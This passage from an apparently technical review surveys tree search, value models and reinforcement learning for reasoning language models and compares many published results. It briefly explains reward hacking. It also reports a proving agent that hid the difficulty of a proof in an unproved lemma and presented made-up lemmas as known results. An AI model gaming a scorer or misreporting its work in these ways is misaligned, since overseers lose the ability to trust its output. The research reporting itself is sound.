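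$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. The scores have standard deviation √(σ_q² + σ_e²), so the highest of N scores is on average a_N times that amount, where a_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives the expected true quality of the winner:

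$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{a_N\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma_e/\sigma_q)^2}}$$

For N = 64, a_N is about 2.3, so a perfect scorer finds a candidate 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the scorer's error is twice as large as the spread in quality, the gain shrinks by a factor of √5 to about 1.0, which a perfect scorer would achieve with four candidates. The winner's score is then about 5.2 standard deviations of quality above average, and four fifths of that advantage is error.

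If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, more candidates still help, though slowly. Going from 64 candidates to 1,024 raises the gain from about 1.0 to about 1.5. This model explains why a noisy scorer wastes candidates, but not why accuracy can fall as a search grows, which Snell and colleagues found with beam search on easy problems. For accuracy to fall, some bad answers must score extremely well. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top score. A batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing such an answer, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

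Reward hacking is a stronger form of the same effect. Best-of-N can select the overrated answer only as often as the policy writes it. Reinforcement learning makes the answer more likely each time it gets a high score, so something the policy did once in 1,000 attempts can become its usual behaviour.

Real value models can make large errors. Kazemnejad's group sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and found the best one by completing the solution 256 times from each. They checked whether the value network that PPO trains had given that step its highest estimate. For most of the training run, the network did little better than picking one of the five at random. It also rated some hopeless partial solutions as promising and some promising ones as hopeless.

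Kazemnejad and colleagues scored each step by averaging the results of nine fresh completions from it, instead of using PPO's value network. This picked out the best next step far more reliably. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for a model of 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for one of 7 billion. But the updates were so much better that the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total time, and the larger one in about two thirds.

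Their models wrote fairly short solutions. For a chain of 4,000 tokens with 100 steps, nine completions per step would take about 1.8 million tokens. To score long chains of thought accurately, a developer would have to find a method that uses less compute or score far fewer steps.

### Rewordings of the same idea

Counting visits works well in Go because different moves are usually different ideas. A language model can write the same idea in many ways, and UCT treats each wording as a separate branch with its own count. Zhang's group call this "count fragmentation".

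One of their trees contained three branches from the same point. Branches A and B made the same substitution in different words and arrived at the same quadratic equation, while branch C used symmetric sums instead. The search had visited A eight times and the others once each, so UCT gave B and C equal bonuses, which would be 0.76 each with c at 0.5. If the visits to A and B were counted together, for a total of nine, B's bonus would fall to 0.25 and the search would be much more likely to try C.

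The paper proves how much this can cost. It measures regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. For a single repeated decision, as the number of choices T grows,

$$R_{\text{separate}} \approx 2\ln T \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}} \approx 2\ln T \sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c}$$

where c runs over the inferior strategies, m_c is the number of equivalent actions (here, wordings) for strategy c, and Δ_c is how much worse its average reward is than the best. If every inferior strategy has m equivalent actions, separate counts multiply the leading cost by m. A second theorem extends this to trees with fixed rewards, where the costs add up along the best path.

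The theorems apply to very long searches in which the program already knows which actions are equivalent, but the experiments stopped at 128 iterations per problem. Both selection rules in the theorem begin by trying every action once. With ten strategies, each worded ten ways, they would use 100 of those 128 iterations before the shared counts could save any.

A real search has no record of which branches are equivalent, so Zhang and colleagues estimate visit counts that similar branches share. Whenever their training search visits a piece of reasoning, the program takes the language model's internal representation of each token and pairs it with 20 new coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1. A small added network learns to predict the flips. Since they are random, its best prediction for a recurring representation is the average of the flips so far. After one visit, every average is +1 or −1,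 so its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, so the network's squared output gives an estimate of the visit count. Similar representations produce similar outputs, so a reworded step starts with some of the original's count. UCT then uses these estimates in place of actual visit counts.

The group tested the method on five mathematics competitions. The scores below are averages over 16 answers per problem:

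| Search used in training | Search used to answer | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best variant) | None | 23.92% | 53.83% |
| MCTS, visit counts | None | 22.33% | 53.29% |
| MCTS, learned counts | None | 24.25% | 54.00% |
| MCTS, visit counts | MCTS, visit counts | 27.83% | 62.13% |
| MCTS, learned counts | MCTS, visit counts | 29.00% | 63.79% |
| MCTS, learned counts | MCTS, learned counts | 32.79% | 66.50% |

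The last two rows use the same policy, so the learned counts alone added 3.79 and 2.71 percentage points. The search also generated 42% fewer tokens with Qwen2.5 and 22% fewer with Qwen3, in about the same time. On questions that required looking up facts, where the trees had fewer branches, the gain with a fixed policy was only about half a point.

The benefit in training was much smaller. When the models answered without search, training with learned counts beat the best variant of reinforcement learning without a tree by 0.33 and 0.17 points. The comparison also does not include a majority vote. The search rewarded branches whose answers agreed with the majority in the tree, which gave it some of the benefit of voting that a single chain of thought lacks.

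It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from the cause the theorem describes. The group froze the counting network while the models answered questions, so visiting a branch during that search did not raise its learned count. The counts measured how familiar an idea was from training, and the search may have gained just from favouring unusual ideas. The counts also did not follow meaning very closely. Their rank correlation with a standard measure of text similarity was between 0.25 and 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate test, 16 updates on one branch raised the counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered the counts of branches with different reasoning by 3.2%.

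Independent sampling also repeats ideas, but a majority vote makes use of the repetition by treating agreement as evidence. When MCTS explores a reworded version of a failed idea, most of that computation is wasted. Count fragmentation is therefore a plausible reason for MCTS to do worse than sampling with the same amount of computation, and developers can partly fix it.

### Context lost between branches

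When a branch fails, the search normally passes only a number back up the tree. Suppose a model is looking for a whole number. On one branch it proves that the number must be even, but then makes a mistake and gets the wrong answer, so the search records a 0. On the next branch the model reads only the question and what it has written on that new branch, so it may spend thousands of tokens testing odd numbers. In a single long chain of thought, the model could still use the proof.

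Remembering failed attempts matters less in Go than in mathematics, because the board shows everything needed to choose a move. A failed line of play may suggest a good move elsewhere, but the rules don't require the program to remember it. In mathematics, much of what a failed attempt produces is true and useful.

The evidence is indirect. R1's long chains beat a vote over GPT-4o's short ones, but R1 was also trained differently. PRISM-MCTS, a tree search whose branches share memories, scored slightly below a single chain of thought on hard MATH problems when those memories were removed. This suggests that sharing text between branches helps, and that a tree search can be built to do it.

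Keeping everything in one text has drawbacks too. A model that reads its earlier attempts may repeat their mistakes, whereas a new branch starts without those attempts. The model may also change a correct answer to a wrong one, as Snell and colleagues' model often did. A single long text also takes more computation, since ten attempts of 1,000 tokens in one chain involve about ten times as many comparisons between tokens as ten separate attempts. Wang's group combined the two approaches by letting the model backtrack freely within each block and branching only between blocks.

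### Are value models merely undertrained?

Tree search could discard branches more safely and score them with less noise if a model could learn to estimate the value of unfinished text accurately. DeepSeek had doubts about whether a model could learn this, and in November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put them to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in an interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever replied that this sounded like "such lack of faith in deep learning". He said the task might be difficult but deep learning could do it, and he fully expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

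Sutskever wants value functions because they could make training faster. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, if a model concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is unpromising, training could immediately discourage the decision to start on it. Sutskever cited no experiments, and this is not an argument for building a search tree. He also said that anything one can do with a value function one can do without it, "just more slowly".

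The best evidence for his view comes from ByteDance. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, began with standard PPO, which brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 5% on the 2024 AIME. The value model had started as a copy of a reward model that had learned to score finished answers, so it misjudged unfinished ones. The policy's answers became very short and it stopped reasoning. Removing single parts of the full method shows what mattered most:

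| Part removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Training the value model before the policy | 11% |
| Training the value model on final outcomes only | 33% |
| Adjusting λ to the length of the answer | 45% |
| Extra training on correct answers | 54% |

In PPO, λ controls how far training relies on the final reward instead of the value model. The team set it to 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), or 0.998 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. With this setting, the final reward keeps 82% of its weight 100 tokens before the end, compared with 0.6% at the usual setting of 0.95. Near the beginning of the answer its weight is almost zero, so the policy was learning almost entirely from the value model there. The policy could hardly have improved so much if the value model's estimates had been worthless.

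Adding a value model explains only part of the new method's ten-point lead over ByteDance's earlier one, because the new method also trained directly on correct answers. Without that training, the lead was four points.

*VinePPO* is evidence that a value network needs more than further training. Kazemnejad's group checked for undertraining by measuring explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the network's predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained network, yet the network could barely rank five possible next steps.

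Both results can be true if most of the variation in the chance of success is between problems. Suppose a model's chance of success is about 0.9 throughout one problem and 0.1 throughout another, and different steps raise or lower it by 0.05. A network that always outputs 0.9 for the first problem and 0.1 for the second accounts for more than 98% of the variation. But it can't help a search choose the next step, because it gives every step in a problem the same value.

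Making the network bigger may not help either. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed when continuing from an unfinished solution. They repeated the training ten times at each size. The error was about the same at every size but varied a lot between repetitions.

Shan and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary value model has to produce its estimate in a single pass, which may be too little computation to check the algebra of a half-finished proof or work out what comes next. So they had the value model write a chain of thought before giving a score from 0 to 10. These models improved more reliably with size. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, they eventually produced better policies than an ordinary value model or no value model at all.

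This supports Sutskever's belief that deep learning can solve the problem, but it took a different kind of value model, not just more training. The new kind also uses a lot of compute, since a search with hundreds of branches would need hundreds of extra chains of thought to score them.

Even a good value model may not be worth using in training. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Batch size, the number of attempts used in each update, mattered most. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 attempts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise in GRPO's estimates, but it doesn't remove bias caused by a wrong value model.

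The value model was more useful on long tasks, where a model worked at a command line for up to 64 turns. On these, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). With 2,048 attempts, the two methods tied. DeepSeek used 512 attempts per update for R1-Zero, so a value model might not have helped much on mathematics, although DeepSeek's model was much larger and its answers much longer than those in these experiments.

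A value model's success in training doesn't show that it could guide a search. The value models that Wei and colleagues used were given information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the tests that would grade the task. This is legitimate in training, but that information isn't available when a user asks a new question.

The value model that Wang and colleagues built had no such help and still improved a search through long chains of thought. With the smallest policy, accuracy was 45.7% when this model guided the search, and 42.3% when they used a model of the same size trained on the same data to compare finished answers, so learning to judge unfinished text helped. But the correct values change whenever the policy improves, since a stronger policy may successfully complete an attempt that a weaker one would fail. AlphaZero could update its values by playing more games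 against itself. For a reasoning model, updating them could mean generating and checking millions of new chains of thought.

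## Where has tree search worked with language models?

Tree search has worked best with language models where a program can check every move exactly, as in formal proofs and board games. Some groups have also improved models by building search trees during reinforcement learning and discarding them afterwards, though most of these gains are small. Both approaches avoid some of the difficulties DeepSeek had, such as judging unfinished text with a learned model.

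### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI developers use Lean most. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof as a series of tactics, each of which carries out one elementary step. Lean runs the tactics in order and keeps a list of the remaining goals, and the proof is correct when the list is empty.

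Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 for every whole number n. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two: the formula holds for 0, and if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. An arithmetic tactic can then prove the first. If the model writes a tactic that doesn't apply, Lean returns an error message.

This removes several causes of failure. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, but in Lean each tactic is a step. Lean checks whether the step is legal, so no learned model has to, and a policy can't earn a reward with a proof that merely looks convincing. Like a Go position, the list of goals holds nearly everything the search needs to continue. If two differently worded tactics leave the same goals, a program can detect that they lead to the same state, so the search need not split its visit counts between them.

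Two difficulties remain. A tactic can cite any known theorem or contain a formula that the model has to invent, so nobody can list all the legal moves. Lean also doesn't show whether an open goal is provable, so a legal tactic can replace a true goal with a false one, and the search may then spend hours on it. A prover that uses tree search therefore still needs a policy to propose tactics and a way to estimate which goals are promising. Unlike a search through ordinary text, though, it can drop a branch with certainty if it proves that the goal there is false.

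### AlphaProof

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Each node of its search tree is an unfinished Lean proof and each move is a tactic, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a later blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers.

The developers had to change MCTS for proofs. In Go, a player needs only one good move at each turn, but a tactic such as induction creates several goals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof therefore uses a special kind of node that passes back the value of its hardest goal. If an induction creates two goals with values of 0.9 and 0.2, their average of 0.55 would rank it above a tactic that leaves a single goal worth 0.4. AlphaProof uses 0.2 instead, so it correctly prefers the other tactic.

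DeepMind trained the system by having it try to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and learn from the proofs it found. DeepSeek could not keep this loop going with ordinary text. In Lean, an error in the value model can slow the search, but it can't put a wrong proof into the training data.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Nature Asia (2025) puts the combined score at silver-medal level and reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

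During those days, besides searching for proofs, AlphaProof also generated variations of each contest problem and continued its reinforcement learning on them. The Olympiad result therefore shows that AlphaZero's combination of tree search and reinforcement learning can work with a language model and an exact checker, but we can't tell from it how much of the success came from the search.

### Provers with and without a tree

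DeepSeek's theorem provers used tree search and later dropped it. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from August 2024, writes a complete proof and has Lean check it. If Lean finds an error, the program keeps the part before it, divides that part into nodes and adds Lean's list of goals to the text. A version of MCTS then chooses a node from which the model writes a new ending. On miniF2F, a test set of 244 competition-style problems, the model's best score rose from 60.2% without tree search to 63.5% with it, or eight more problems. So even with an exact checker, most of the score came from writing many whole proofs.

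DeepSeek-Prover-V2 followed in April 2025 and stopped using tree search. A general model broke each hard theorem into smaller statements, and a small prover worked on those one by one. DeepSeek trained on the assembled proofs, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof. The finished model writes a chain of thought and then a whole proof. Its largest version solved 88.9% of miniF2F, but it has 671 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for V1.5, so the scores don't show whether dropping tree search helped or hurt.

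*LeanTree* (2025), a set of tools for proof search, provides a little evidence for working step by step. In a preliminary experiment, an existing language model did better when it was shown the intermediate state of the proof during the search than when it generated proofs without seeing it. The paper also reports that a program reading Lean's output can wrongly accept a proof that contains certain tactics, which search Lean's library for a theorem that might fit. Some of the proofs that DeepSeek presented for V2 have this fault.

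Both approaches produced systems that each proved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's Aristotle ran a Monte Carlo search over Lean states. ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs lemma by lemma and revised them using Lean's feedback. Each system used a separate program for geometry.

The clearest comparison so far comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who worked on unsolved problems. Their basic agent runs several copies of a Gemini model independently, with no search tree. Each copy reasons in a chain of thought and edits a Lean file. Lean checks the file after every turn and returns any errors. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

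The full agent adds two kinds of search. The model can send a gap to AlphaProof, which looks for a proof or disproof. A program also keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs and chooses which ones to develop using a formula related to UCT. The formula needs a value for each unfinished proof, but Lean can only check whether a proof is complete. So a cheaper Gemini model compares the unfinished proofs in pairs, and the program turns the results into ratings like those used in chess.

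One of the problems, open since 1996, concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. The question was whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers in a certain technical sense. The language model planned a proof and passed the gaps to AlphaProof, which closed all but one in ten minutes. The model classified the remaining goal as too big and split it into smaller lemmas. AlphaProof then proved everything in under three minutes, establishing that the answer is no. The chain of thought supplied the plan and AlphaProof filled in fairly short pieces, so no search tree had to cover the whole argument.

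The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems. It solved all of them, so search was not necessary for any of these proofs, although the basic agent cost more on the hardest. They see a shift from specially trained provers towards simple loops as language models improve. But they tested the basic agent only on Erdős problems that the full agent had already solved, so we don't know how the two would compare on the other 344.

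In the highest-rated unfinished proofs, the model often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases, the model presented the missing lemma as a known result, but the researchers found that it had made the lemma up. The rating model still scored these drafts highly, which is a familiar problem in judging unfinished work, but Lean didn't accept any of them as proofs.

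Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent found proofs that relied on an unintended reading of the word "density". The researchers amended the statements, and the agent solved the amended versions too.

### Search outside the model and inside its text

Board games also have definite states and exact rules. In December 2024, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them, mainly chess, to compare a search tree kept by a program with one that the model writes out. They trained a language model on game data until it could reliably track the position, list the legal moves and estimate their values. In the external version, a program ran MCTS and called the model for moves and values. In the internal version, the model wrote a search tree as text and then chose a move.

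Both versions played substantially better than the same model without search, and the system reached grandmaster level in chess while searching about as much as a human player does. The value model was much less of an obstacle than it was for DeepSeek, which had trouble training one on text. A strong chess engine could label as many positions as the researchers wanted, but no such engine exists for half-finished arguments. The internal version also shows that a model can learn to do a useful tree search within a single text, though the researchers had to train it on written-out searches.

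*TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) tested a mixture of the two. Its model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, writes several possible next moves together and marks each as open, a dead end or the goal. A program then copies the open branches into separate texts, and the model continues each one. The model can see the moves it has already suggested when it writes the next, so it is less likely to propose the same move twice. Separating the texts also keeps failed branches from interfering with the others.

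They compared this with four other methods on the Game of 24, on finding a path through a grid, and on OpenAI's grade-school problems:

| Method | Game of 24 | 10×10 grid | 20×20 grid | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, trained on solutions | 17.0% | 78.2% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| One attempt, trained with GRPO | 15.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% | 60.8% |
| Whole search written as one text | 47.0% | 99.7% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
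| Tree of Thoughts | 32.0% | 95.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% |
| Branches written by the model | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |

The models had trained only on the smaller grids. Tree of Thoughts received credit if any of its first 100 finished branches was right, while the other methods had one try.

Both kinds of written search beat Tree of Thoughts by a wide margin on the puzzles, except on the small grid, where all three did well. The difference may come from training. The two written methods learned from complete search trees, including dead ends, which a program can generate from the puzzles' rules. Tree of Thoughts used a model trained only on correct solutions. The GRPO scores on the grids are far below those of ordinary training, so that run probably went badly and is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

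The tree method solved every Game of 24 puzzle, but on the grade-school problems its advantage over GRPO, a plain reinforcement learning method, shrinks to only 0.8 percentage points. These problems are written in ordinary language and no rules define the possible next steps, so Kim and colleagues had to build their training trees from sampled steps and known solutions.

### How shared beginnings give each step a value

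The other successful use of trees is in training on ordinary text. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If several answers branch from shared beginnings, a program can compare the results that followed each beginning and give each step its own credit, without a process reward model.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Four start with step A and four with step B, and each group divides again:

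| Step | Answers that contain it | Correct answers | Value | Change from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| A, then A1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| A, then A2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, then B1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| B, then B2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

The value of a step is the share of answers through it that are correct. GRPO would give every token in the wrong answer that goes through A and A2 an advantage of −1. The tree gives A +0.25, A2 −0.25 and the ending −0.50, so training encourages the good first step even though the answer is wrong.

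Using tree search only during training avoids several of DeepSeek's difficulties. There is no learned step scorer for the policy to exploit and no value model to retrain, because the current policy generates new trees at every update. A program checks the finished answers. Unlike a search at answer time, the tree doesn't have to lead to the right answer, since the model can learn from failed branches as well as successful ones. Users don't wait for a search, because the finished model writes a single chain.

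The values are noisy, however. If A's true success rate were 0.5, at least three of its four answers would be correct 31% of the time. Like GRPO, the method relies on averaging over many questions. It also needs answers that a program can check.

### TreeRL

*TreeRL*, from researchers at Tsinghua University and the California Institute of Technology, grows its trees differently from MCTS. The model first writes a few complete answers. A program then finds the tokens where the model was least certain what to write, and has it write new endings from those points. Many of these tokens are words such as "since", "but" and "wait". Every branch runs to a final answer, so the program never has to score unfinished text.

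The reward for a step s adds two comparisons, one with the question as a whole and one with the previous step:

$$R(s) = \frac{[V(s) - V(\text{question})] + [V(s) - V(\text{previous})]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Here V is the value and n(s) is the number of answers that contain the step. Early steps appear in many answers and would dominate training if they counted in full each time, so the division reduces their weight. In the example, A gets (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25 and A2 gets (0 − 0.25)/√2, or about −0.18.

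Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how often each way of sampling found at least one correct answer on 500 hard mathematics problems. They used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Answers | Tokens per problem | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 16 | 19,858 | 52.4% |
| Tree, uncertain points | 30 | 22,268 | 56.9% |
| Independent answers | 64 | 79,367 | 67.4% |
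| Tree, random points | 136 | 89,452 | 70.0% |
| Tree, uncertain points | 136 | 77,768 | 71.0% |

Letting answers share their beginnings produces about twice as many of them for a similar number of tokens. Classical MCTS also produced about twice as many different answers as independent sampling, but it found a correct one less often with the same compute. It builds answers step by step over many rounds, which current inference software handles poorly. The researchers got better results from a tree only after dropping most of what defines MCTS.

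They then trained three models with trees and with ordinary independent answers. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one programming test:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Independent answers | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4, 9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, trained on R1's answers | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

The trees helped all three models, but perhaps not because they assigned credit more finely. For each question, TreeRL trained on 30 answers and the ordinary method on 16 independent ones. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only 16 of TreeRL's 30 answers, its average score fell to about 41.3%, no better than with independent answers. This suggests that the main benefit was having more answers to train on for the same number of generated tokens. Sampling the trees took about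 twice as long, however.

Another group got almost no benefit from TreeRL. In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. On six mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1% with TreeRL and 55.0% with GRPO, while the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.9% with TreeRL and 66.3% with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues did better with their own tree method, which scored 57.2% and 68.7%. It branches at steps that strongly influence the later text, as measured inside the network. These are often steps where the model plans or checks its work. But the method also skips questions that are too easy and ensures that the model can learn from every answer in a batch. Plain reinforcement learning could use both improvements without a tree.

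### DeepSearch

*DeepSearch* keeps more of MCTS and asks whether it can help when plain reinforcement learning has stopped working. Its starting point was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, at a cost of 24,000 GPU-hours. The researchers continued the training in two ways and measured the average score on six mathematics tests:

| Further training | Steps | GPU-hours | Average score |
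|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Plain, with a penalty for large changes | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Plain, with a penalty for large changes | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

Plain training had nearly stalled, and a short run with tree search did better than a plain run that used almost six times as many GPU-hours. The paper also calls DeepSearch 72 times as efficient as the original training, but that comparison makes little sense because DeepSearch started from the model that the original training produced.

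The version of tree search that the researchers adopted took about 18 minutes per tree on very hard problems. To make this practical, they searched only on questions that the model usually got wrong, and they stored correct solutions for reuse.

In a series of tests, the results depended on the details of the method. A basic form of MCTS lowered the model's average from 61.70% to 60.27%. Changing how the tree assigns values to steps brought it to 61.85%, and adjusting how those values enter the training brought it to 62.32%. Changing the selection rule then raised it to 62.95%. DeepSearch compares all the unexplored ends of the tree at once and extends the best, whereas UCT works down from the root.

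The choice of wrong answers also mattered. When DeepSearch trained on randomly chosen wrong answers instead of those in which the model was most confident, it averaged 62.09%, practically the same as the best result from plain training, though it used less computation. DeepSearch's full lead over plain training is under one percentage point and comes from one small model, so for now it is only a promising sign that the method could help stalled training runs.

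### Are tree methods better than GRPO?

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, tested two other tree methods alongside GRPO. TreePO branches after segments of a fixed length, and FR3E branches where the model is least certain of the next token. The scores show how often at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over four mathematics tests:

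| Model | GRPO | TreePO | FR3E | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 28.4% | 26.9% | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 48.5% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 49.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 55.8% |

TreePO and FR3E did about as well as GRPO. Zhang and colleagues cite this result in their 2026 paper on exploration counts as evidence that a tree is not enough by itself. Their own experiments support this. When the models answered without search, training with ordinary MCTS beat a standard variant of GRPO by only 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points, a smaller gain than that of the best variant without a tree.

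The last column shows ROSE, another tree method, which Zhao and colleagues propose. They noticed that a model can be uncertain between two words, such as "can" and "need", that lead to the same reasoning, so ROSE branches where the likely next words differ in meaning. It also starts about half of its answers from the beginning, independently of the tree. Without these independent answers, its scores fell to 26.4%, 48.8% and 49.3%, about level with GRPO or below it. Branches from one answer tend to resemble it, and the independent answers seem to supply the variety.

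ROSE's seemingly large lead in the table comes from small tests. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead amounts to three more AIME problems out of 60 and five more MATH problems out of 500. The group also reported each method's best score on each test during training, which makes chance differences more likely.

### Do these results contradict DeepSeek's report?

These results mostly fit DeepSeek's experience. DeepSeek struggled to guide a search through ordinary text with a learned value model and then improve both models from the results. AlphaProof made a similar loop work where Lean guaranteed the results. TreeRL and ROSE work on ordinary text, but they do without the value model and calculate the value of each step from finished answers. Methods closer to classical MCTS also had disappointing results. TreeRL found such a method less efficient than independent sampling, and DeepSearch's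 first version damaged the model.

The results are evidence against the popular reading of DeepSeek's report, that trees have no place in training a reasoning model. A developer can get more answers from the same number of tokens by having the answers share their opening tokens, and may be able to restart a stalled training run. It is unknown whether these benefits are worth the extra complexity for a large model. The models in these reinforcement learning experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and TreeRL limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and eventually wrote answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

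Scale could change the result in either direction. Longer answers have longer beginnings to share, so a tree could save more computation. But a stronger model trained on far more answers may gain less from crediting individual steps, since averaging over many answers already reveals much of which steps help. Plain reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's first small models and succeeded on larger ones, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from small models. A developer would have to train a model of R1-Zero's size with and without the tree, using the same amount of computation, to settle the question.

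## What is known about search in the frontier models of 2026?

The companies that could afford to run that comparison publish very little about how they train their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have disclosed more about what their models do while answering. Since o3, they have described single chains of thought that run for hours, parallel attempts at one question, and groups of agents that send each other messages. None of these descriptions mentions a search tree with values and visit counts.

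### Many attempts behind one answer

OpenAI sells a more expensive "Pro" version of its main reasoning models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model run with parallel test-time compute, and lists it as the successor to o3 Pro. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) again describes the Pro version as the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute.

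A Pro answer therefore comes from the same weights as an ordinary one, with more computation run in parallel. The natural reading of "parallel test-time compute" is search in the loose sense, with several independent attempts, but the phrase could also describe attempts that use one another's output, or a tree search that extends many branches at once.

Google's counterpart is Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that it explores several possible solutions at once and combines them, instead of following a single chain of thought. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model can also revise and combine ideas before it answers.

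Combining attempts does more than best-of-N, which only picks one of them. If one attempt proves a useful lemma and then gets stuck, while another finishes the problem but assumes the lemma without proof, neither is a complete solution, but a model that reads both could join them. MCTS doesn't normally combine branches either, because they share only scores. So Deep Think, as Google describes it, fits none of the four meanings of "search" exactly.

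Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking*, published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, gave the most detail, though about an experiment rather than a product. In the released model, extended thinking was a single chain of thought with a budget that developers could set. Accuracy on mathematics questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens.

The researchers also tried parallel sampling on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Claude scored 84.8% using compute equivalent to 256 independent samples, a learned scoring model and a thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens per sample. The scoring model kept improving the result after majority voting had levelled off. Using the full budget would take about 16 million tokens per question, although Claude usually stopped well short of it. This method is best-of-N sampling and does not involve a tree search. Anthropic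 said the model it was releasing did not offer parallel sampling.

### How OpenAI described its Olympiad model

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit.

OpenAI's core IMO team was Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown named three ingredients: much longer thinking, progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and more parallel compute, which had "a multi-agent component". He said the team probably couldn't give much detail about the techniques, but that all of them were general-purpose. "Multi-agent" could mean anything from independent attempts with a judge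 to a division of labour.

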